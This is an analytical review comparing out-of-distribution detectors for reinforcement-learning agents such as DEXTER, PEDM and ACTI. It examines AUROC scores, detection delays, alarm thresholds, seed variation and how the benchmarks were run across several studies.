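Three groups have compared DEXTER with PEDM: DEXTER's inventors, Prashant and colleagues, and Mittag and colleagues. These are the average AUROC values:

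| Test | Shifts | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEXTER's inventors, 2024 | Time-correlated observation noise | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| DEXTER's inventors, 2024 | Time-correlated state noise | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| DEXTER's inventors, 2024 | Older shifts, minor | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| DEXTER's inventors, 2024 | Older shifts, severe | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Prashant and colleagues, 2025 | Disturbed actions | 0.79 | 0.71 |
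| Prashant and colleagues, 2025 | Altered physical parameters | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Mittag and colleagues, November 2026 | Four shared shifts | 0.905 | 0.917 |
| Mittag and colleagues, November 2026 | Fifteen extra combinations | 0.71 | 0.79 |

DEXTER led by 0.24 on observation noise but trailed by 0.012 on the four shared shifts. These results are compatible because the tests pose different problems, even though both use the label "noise".

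The 2024 tests changed only the pattern of existing noise, which is hard or impossible to detect from a single transition. The November noise shift added random errors to readings that had been mostly free of them. These errors make individual transitions look wrong, so PEDM can detect the change without using earlier transitions. Dropped readings and a sudden shift in all the readings also show up in single transitions.

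The November study's closest equivalent to time-correlated noise is the correlation break, which shuffles readings across time. PEDM scored highest in all five environments where the shift qualified, averaging 0.92 against DEXTER's 0.77. Shuffling makes neighbouring readings inconsistent with each other, which is what PEDM checks for. DEXTER's advantage therefore seems to be limited to changes over time that are nearly invisible from one timestep to the next.

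Prashant and colleagues, who invented neither detector, found that DEXTER beat PEDM on disturbed actions in all four of their environments and lost to it on altered parameters in all four. This is decent evidence that the two detectors have different strengths, and that DEXTER's success isn't just a product of its inventors' benchmark.

The studies disagree about small faults. DEXTER did best on nearly all the minor shifts in the 2024 comparison, but PEDM was ahead at the lowest severity in the November one. The results could both be right, because the minor shifts in 2024 changed actions, body mass or outside forces, while three of the four shared shifts in November changed observations. But score drift could also have affected the 2024 comparison, though not the November one. A matched-time test of the 2024 shifts would help resolve this, but none of these groups has run one.

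Detection times carry over between studies even less well than AUROC. In 2024, DEXTER+C took between 8 and 43 timesteps to detect time-correlated observation noise in Cartpole and Acrobot. In November it averaged 131.8. The two studies tested different shifts, and a missed fault also raises the average much more in the later one. Episodes lasted about 200 timesteps in the earlier study and 500 or 1,000 in the later one, where at least 333 timesteps remain after onset. If the detector never raises an alarm, all of those remaining timesteps count towards the average.

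### Two LunarLander runs by one group

Mittag and colleagues tested LunarLander twice, with one agent in July 2026 and ten in November. Both runs use matched-time comparisons and 30 clean fitting episodes, so they should be easier to compare than two groups' papers. Three shifts have published scores for both PEDM and the time-series features:

| Shift | PEDM, July | PEDM, November | Time-series features, July | Time-series features, November |
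|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics scaling | 0.927 | 0.790 | 0.899 | 0.723 |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.799 | 0.657 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.514 |

Both detectors did much worse on dynamics scaling and gradual drift in the second run, but PEDM stayed ahead on all three shifts.

It would be natural to blame the drop on the July agent being unusually easy to monitor. But the July figures come from a single severity, while the November figures average five. For dynamics scaling, the July score matches severity 0.8, the highest level in a separate PEDM test:

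$$\frac{0.608+0.714+0.826+0.882+0.927}{5} = 0.791 .$$

The average over the five July severities is almost exactly the November score of 0.790. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because severity levels in the November study were set by their effect on the data and may not match the July multipliers. Still, averaging over severities is enough to produce the whole drop, even if the agents do not differ.

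The November intervals support this. For dynamics scaling, the interval for the mean of ten agents is 0.764 to 0.821, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 between agents. The July score is 0.137 above the November mean, so only a very unusual agent could explain the gap by itself. For delayed observations, the standard deviation is about 0.06, so the rise of 0.036 could easily be ordinary variation between agents.

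Averaging over severities would, if anything, have lowered PEDM's score on delayed observations. With a shorter delay, the old action is more likely to match the current one, and when the two match, PEDM has nothing to detect.

Other things changed too. The July agent stopped training when it met a performance rule, while the group kept all ten November agents however well they played. In November, 5 per cent of the actions in LunarLander were random. The runs therefore can't isolate the effect of the agents, but they are a good reason not to read the drop as a failure to reproduce the July result.

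Even within this group, the same name can refer to different shifts. The shift called action-dependent dynamics made each change in state larger in July and smaller in November. The definitions of dynamics scaling and of gradual drift in LunarLander didn't change, so this problem doesn't affect the table.

### Inventors usually rank their own detector first

The papers that introduced these five detectors all ranked them first overall, although not on every shift:

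| Detector | In the paper that introduced it | In other groups' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent quantile network | Ahead of the other types of predictor | Tied with PEDM on its own benchmark, much worse on PEDM's |
| PEDM | First in almost all of its new environments | Behind DEXTER in 30 of 32 noise tests, first of eight detectors in July 2026 |
| DEXTER | First in 30 of 32 noise tests | Sixth of fifteen in November 2026 |
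| DEEDEE | Ahead of DEXTER by about three points | Absent from both 2026 benchmarks |
| ACTI | First of fifteen | Published only in November 2026 |

Much of this pattern could have an innocent explanation. Researchers design new detectors to fix the failures of old ones, so a new detector should often be better, at least on those failures. For example, Nasvytis and colleagues had a plausible reason to think that PEDM would miss time-correlated noise, built a benchmark to check, and were right. A new detector is also less likely to be published if it loses to an old one.

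Inventors also have the advantage of knowing their own method well. Aljaafari and colleagues tuned DEEDEE's kernel width on 100 extra episodes, but compared it with the 2024 scores for PEDM and DEXTER. This can favor the new method even if nobody intends it to.

A less innocent explanation is that researchers try several shifts, severities or versions of a rival detector and report the combination that makes their own look best. The published tables can't show whether any of these groups did this. The November study is better protected than the others because it used blind severities and planned comparisons.

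Later tests suggest that the wins inventors reported for their own detectors were real but limited to certain kinds of shift. PEDM came first in a July study by authors with no detector of their own in the comparison, and DEXTER beat PEDM on disturbed actions in a paper by competitors. Neither detector kept its lead when the shifts changed. So when a detector places first in the paper that introduces it, the result is decent evidence of the kind of shift it handles well, but a poor guide to how it ranks in general.

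### Code, agents and raw results

The July benchmark is the easiest of these studies to check because Mittag and colleagues released the code, the trained agent, the settings and the full results. Each number in their results tables appears in a readable file that also records the seed and software versions that produced it. Someone else could rerun the experiment with the same agent to check the calculations, then train a new agent to see whether the ranking holds.

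Nasvytis and colleagues released their code and supplementary materials, which let Aljaafari and colleagues use their detectors. Aljaafari and colleagues promised to release the code for DEEDEE. The November paper also refers to open-sourcing its code, agents and results. It warns that later researchers can fit their detectors to a public set of shifts, and recommends testing on kinds of shift that a detector's developers have not seen.

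Most of the published scores have been measured only once, and none of these papers reproduces another group's full results table with newly trained agents. PEDM's inventors reused Danesh and Fern's benchmark. Nasvytis and colleagues reran PEDM in two of its four environments, but left out the detectors it was originally compared with. The same group did both LunarLander runs.

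## How seeds, thresholds and tuning move the results

Retraining the agent, averaging the scores over a longer window or moving the alarm threshold can change a detector's results even when the detection method stays the same. A few published experiments vary one of these choices at a time, and some of the effects are as large as the differences between families of detectors.

### Why the agent is the unit to repeat

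Two agents trained the same way but with different random seeds can behave differently, because the seed determines the network's starting weights and the actions the agent tries while exploring. One lander might come down slowly, while another drops fast and brakes late. Their clean episodes then differ, so the detectors fitted on those episodes differ too.

Recording more episodes of one agent doesn't reveal any of this variation. Suppose a detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05 between agents and another 0.05 between episodes of the same agent. The standard error of its average AUROC, as an estimate for agents in general, would be:

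| Test | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 agent, 20 episodes | 0.051 |
| 1 agent, 200 episodes | 0.050 |
| 10 agents, 20 episodes each | 0.016 |

Treating the 20 episodes in the first row as independent gives a standard error of 0.011, less than a quarter of the true value.

In their November 2026 study, Mittag and colleagues counted each agent as a single observation. Their July study had only one agent, and a single seed also set the detectors' starting weights. Danesh and Fern trained one agent per environment. Nasvytis and colleagues repeated their noise tests with different onsets and starting states but do not report the spread between agents. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro give standard deviations over five trials, but it is unclear whether they retrained anything between trials. The November study is therefore the only one of the five that clearly measures variation across agents.

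It publishes 95 per cent intervals for the mean of ten agents. Half the width of such an interval is about $1.96/\sqrt{10}$ times the standard deviation between agents, so the intervals imply these rough standard deviations for AUROC on the four shared shifts:

| Environment | PEDM | Time-series features | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
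| Acrobot | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
| HalfCheetah | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Ant | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Humanoid | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Breakout | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

For the first three detectors, the choice of agent affects the results at least as much in LunarLander as in any other environment. The July study tested a single agent, in LunarLander, and PEDM's lead of 0.035 over the time-series features in that study is not much larger than the usual differences between agents in that environment.

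The lead is somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because both detectors monitored the same agent and their scores probably rise and fall together. In November, ACTI's overall interval extended about 0.005 on either side of its average, and PEDM's extended about 0.0035. If the two detectors' scores had varied independently, the interval for ACTI's lead would have extended about 0.006 on either side, but it extended only about 0.0035. Testing every detector on the same agents therefore makes small leads more trustworthy, but measuring how much a lead varies requires more than one agent.

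Training a detector also involves chance. In November, the group trained each learned detector with three random seeds, but the published intervals don't separate variation between these seeds from variation between agents.

### The shrinking gain from knowing the actions

Mittag and colleagues found that giving ACTI the agent's actions raised AUROC by 0.09 in a pilot with one agent, but by only 0.010 in their main study. The pilot's agent may have given an unusually large gain by chance, but the comparison method also changed between the two studies.

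The main study's figures suggest that luck was not the main cause. The average gain ranged from 0.001 in LunarLander and Breakout to 0.024 in Ant, and the interval for the overall gain was 0.008 to 0.011. Even if all the variation behind that interval came from one environment, the standard deviation between its agents would be only about 0.015. A gain of 0.09 would then be about four standard deviations above Ant's average.

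Score drift is a more likely cause. Although ACTI corrects for each timestep, its scores still distinguished later timesteps from earlier ones on clean episodes, while the scores of the version without actions did not. If ACTI's scores drifted upwards, comparing scores before and after a shift would have counted the drift as detection, giving ACTI an advantage over the other version.

The pilot might also have used a different mix of shifts. Knowing the actions adds about 0.16 on delayed observations in LunarLander, even with matched times, so a pilot with several shifts of that kind could have found a large, real gain.

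Using actions improved detection speed more than AUROC. ACTI raised its first alarm 6.4 timesteps sooner than the version without actions. The gain in AUROC might be larger for agents that behave less predictably. Only 5 per cent of the tested agents' actions were random in environments with a fixed list of actions, and the robots' actions had a little noise added. The group did not test more random agents because that would have required training new ones and choosing the shift severities again.

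### Averaging and correcting the scores

Averaging ACTI's latest 20 values helps because it reduces random variation while preserving a lasting change. Suppose clean scores have a mean of 0 and shifted scores a mean of 1, both have a standard deviation of 1, and all the scores are independent. Single scores give an AUROC of 0.76, averages of five give 0.94, and averages of 20 give 0.999.

Averaging scores over a window helps less in practice than in theory, because neighbouring scores are similar and the window still contains clean timesteps just after onset. At the middle severity, Mittag and colleagues found that averaging over 20 timesteps instead of one raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the average detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 timesteps. They also tried windows of 5, 10 and 50 timesteps, and report that a window of five keeps most of the accuracy with less delay.

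The study measured four such changes to ACTI, the first two at the middle severity only:

| Change | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay, in timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 timesteps instead of 1 | +0.040 | +4.0 |
| Correcting for each timestep's normal score instead of one overall normal score | +0.009 | −16.4 |
| Including the agent's actions | +0.010 | −6.4 |
| Adding the state-action distance | −0.001 | +4.7 |

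Correcting the scores for each timestep adds little to AUROC but saves more time than any other change. For example, a lander's scores may normally be high at touchdown and low in free flight. Without the correction, a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms on most landings could miss a fault that doubles the score in mid-flight.

ACTI's overall lead over PEDM is 0.041, almost exactly the effect of the averaging. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lead is an average over all five severities, ranging from 0.096 at the lowest to about 0.01 to 0.02 at the highest ones. If the lead shrinks steadily in between, it is at most about 0.045 at the middle severity. Without averaging, ACTI would lead PEDM there by at most about 0.005, and might well be behind.

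The November paper reports no test of PEDM with the same averaging and correction. This is a serious gap, because a gain of 0.041 would be enough for PEDM to match ACTI. Such a gain is plausible, since the forward-only control beat the plain single-model detector by about 0.049, mostly because of this processing. Anyone with the recorded scores could test PEDM this way without training another agent.

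The closest existing test is PEDM+C, which also combines evidence over time. Nasvytis and colleagues built it by feeding PEDM's scores into a cumulative sum. They report only its detection times, not its AUROC.

The averaging effect is also larger than PEDM's leads over the single model (0.006), DEXTER (0.012) and the time-series features (0.019). DEXTER and the time-series features already use a window of observations, whereas PEDM and the single model score one transition at a time. The differences between these detectors are therefore partly due to how much history each score includes.

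### One dynamics model or five

Danesh and Fern tested their recurrent quantile network as a single model and as an ensemble of five. These are the AUROC values for forecasts one and ten timesteps ahead:

| Environment | One model, 1 step | Five models, 1 step | One model, 10 steps | Five models, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.815 | 0.890 | 0.822 | 0.843 |
| Cartpole | 0.839 | 0.867 | 0.831 | 0.858 |
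| LunarLander | 0.822 | 0.860 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| Ant | 0.831 | 0.865 | 0.796 | 0.847 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.824 | 0.870 | 0.803 | 0.847 |
| Hopper | 0.802 | 0.867 | 0.776 | 0.808 |
| Walker2D | 0.781 | 0.851 | 0.785 | 0.828 |

The ensemble does better in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 0.051 for one step and 0.035 for ten. The one-step gain is about as large as the quantile network's lead over the single-guess network on dynamics faults when both are ensembles of five, so a benchmark that gave one method five models and the other only one could easily rank them in the wrong order.

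Five models also produce five times as many predictions as one, but this probably isn't why they do better. Danesh and Fern varied the number of samples each model draws and found that four were too few, but 32 or 128 were no better overall than the usual eight.

Differences in training settings are harder to rule out as a cause of the ensemble's gain. The five models differed in both starting weights and training settings. A single model might happen to have poor settings, whereas an ensemble averages over good and bad ones, so part of the gain could come from this averaging rather than from the number of models.

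The exact size of the gain is doubtful too. The paper reports the five-model ensemble's one-step results twice, once in this comparison and once divided into sensor and dynamics faults. Both sets cover the same eight faults, so their averages should match, but in every environment they differ, by 0.027 to 0.049. The ensemble did better in all 14 comparisons, so it is reasonable to believe that it helps, but the gain may not be exactly 0.051.

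In the November study, PEDM beat a single model by only 0.006 on the shared shifts, none of which changes the dynamics. Its lead was 0.06 to 0.10 on the extra shifts that change the dynamics in LunarLander and Acrobot. Half of Danesh and Fern's faults change the dynamics, so a benefit between these figures is about what one would expect.

### How a good ranking can produce a late alarm

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector needs one to raise an alarm. Haider and colleagues say this threshold can be set permissively or restrictively, depending on the application and its safety requirements. Published detection delays therefore depend partly on how many false alarms the experimenters were willing to accept.

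In July, PEDM had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors and the longest average delay. It took 271.9 timesteps to raise its first alarm, out of a possible 334. The time-series features took 49.2. The contrast is clear on three of the shifts where PEDM had the best AUROC:

| Shift | PEDM AUROC | PEDM delay | Time-series AUROC | Time-series delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics scaling | 0.927 | 297.3 | 0.899 | 26.9 |
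| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 326.1 | 0.799 | 81.3 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 322.8 | 0.533 | 72.6 |

On action-dependent dynamics, PEDM's average delay was the full 334 timesteps, so it didn't raise a useful alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

Mittag and colleagues attribute this to the threshold. They set PEDM's threshold to its highest score on clean validation data, while the thresholds for most of the other detectors were set to a high percentile of their clean scores.

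A small example shows how this happens. Suppose 99 of 100 clean timesteps score between 1 and 2, and the other, an unusually hard landing, scores 9. After a fault, the score starts at 3 and rises by 0.1 at each timestep for 100 timesteps. Every shifted score is higher than at least 99 of the 100 clean ones, so the AUROC is 0.99. The delay depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Clean timesteps that raise an alarm | First alarm |
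|---|---|---|
| 9, the highest clean score | 0 of 100 | 61 timesteps after onset |
| 2.5 | 1 of 100 | At onset |
| Just below 2, the 95th percentile | 5 of 100 | At onset |

One hard landing delays the alarm by 61 timesteps but barely affects the AUROC. The highest clean score also tends to rise as experimenters collect more validation data, because more episodes include more unusual moments. Extra clean data would then delay the alarm, although it should improve the detector.

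### From 271.9 timesteps to 12.5

In November, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, as they did for nearly all the detectors. PEDM's average delay was 12.5 timesteps, compared with 38.9 for the time-series features. In July, PEDM had the longer delay.

The set of tests changed along with the threshold. The November average covers ten agents in each of six environments, five severities and only the four shared shifts. It leaves out the four shifts on which PEDM had been slowest, or nearly slowest, to raise an alarm, so an easier set of shifts might seem to explain the drop.

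But the mix of shifts can't explain much of the difference in PEDM's delay. The July results give its delay for four individual shifts and its average over all nine, so it averaged about 233 timesteps on the other five, which are the four shared shifts and the correlation break. No shift averaged above 334, so PEDM must have averaged at least 208 timesteps on the four shared shifts. The environments, agents and severities may account for some of the remaining difference, but the threshold is probably the main reason. Rerunning the July scores with a 95th-percentile threshold would settle the question.

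The lower November threshold raises alarms faster but also raises more false ones. If 5 per cent of clean timesteps raise an alarm, a LunarLander episode contains about eight false alarms before the fault begins at timestep 166. An operator who stopped the craft at every alarm would rarely reach the fault. The November threshold would therefore be too low for many real machines, although the July threshold was too high to give useful warnings.

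### PEDM's silent alarms in Reacher

The mismatch between AUROC and detection was even larger in the severe Reacher tests by Nasvytis and colleagues. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98 for both offset actions and an outside force, but PEDM+C almost never raised an alarm. DEXTER+C detected the same faults after 65.6 and 55.2 timesteps, although DEXTER's AUROCs were only 0.66 and 0.69.

A threshold set too high is one possible cause. The threshold is the running total that only 1 per cent of held-out clean episodes should exceed, so with fewer than about 100 of these episodes, a single unusual episode can largely determine its value.

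The rule also subtracts the average clean score from each new score. Outliers can distort that average because PEDM squares its prediction errors, so a prediction that misses by ten times the usual distance gets 100 times the usual score. Suppose 99 of 100 clean timesteps score 1 and the other scores 1,000, which makes the average about 11. If a fault then raises every score to 5, the AUROC is 0.99, but each shifted timestep subtracts 6 from the total, so the alarm never sounds. Clipping extreme scores or using the median would prevent this.

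This may or may not have happened in Reacher, because the published AUROC may not reflect a fall in PEDM's scores. As printed, the algorithm resets a negative total to zero when monitoring an agent but not when setting the threshold. This inconsistency can't explain the missed faults, because it makes the threshold too low, which would cause extra false alarms.

### Why delays from different studies don't compare

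The studies set their thresholds by very different rules:

| Study | Threshold rule | False alarms | Average delays, in timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | Fixed cumulative-sum settings | 7 to 20 per cent of clean timesteps | 2.6 to 10.5, all detectors |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Cumulative sum set on clean episodes | Target of 1 per cent of clean episodes | 1.1 to 201.0, PEDM+C |
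| Mittag and colleagues, July | Highest clean validation score for PEDM | Meant to be very rare | 271.9, PEDM |
| Mittag and colleagues, November | 95th percentile of clean scores for most detectors | About 5 per cent of clean timesteps | 12.5, PEDM |

A false-alarm rate per timestep is far more lenient than the same rate per episode. If each clean timestep had an independent 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, 87 per cent of clean 200-timestep episodes would contain at least one. For only 1 per cent of these episodes to contain an alarm, the rate would have to fall to about one in 20,000 timesteps.

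Even within one study, the alarm rule can matter more than the detector. In November, DEXTER took 46.4 timesteps on average to raise an alarm, while DEXTER+C took 131.8, although it uses the same underlying scores and has nearly the same AUROC. That 85-timestep difference is larger than the gap between DEXTER and PEDM.

A shorter delay is more convincing when the faster detector also raises fewer false alarms, as in Danesh and Fern's results for dynamics faults. Averaged over their seven environments, the quantile network took 4.2 timesteps to raise an alarm and had a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, while the random forest took 8.1 timesteps and had a rate of 16 per cent. A looser threshold could not explain the quantile network's advantage.
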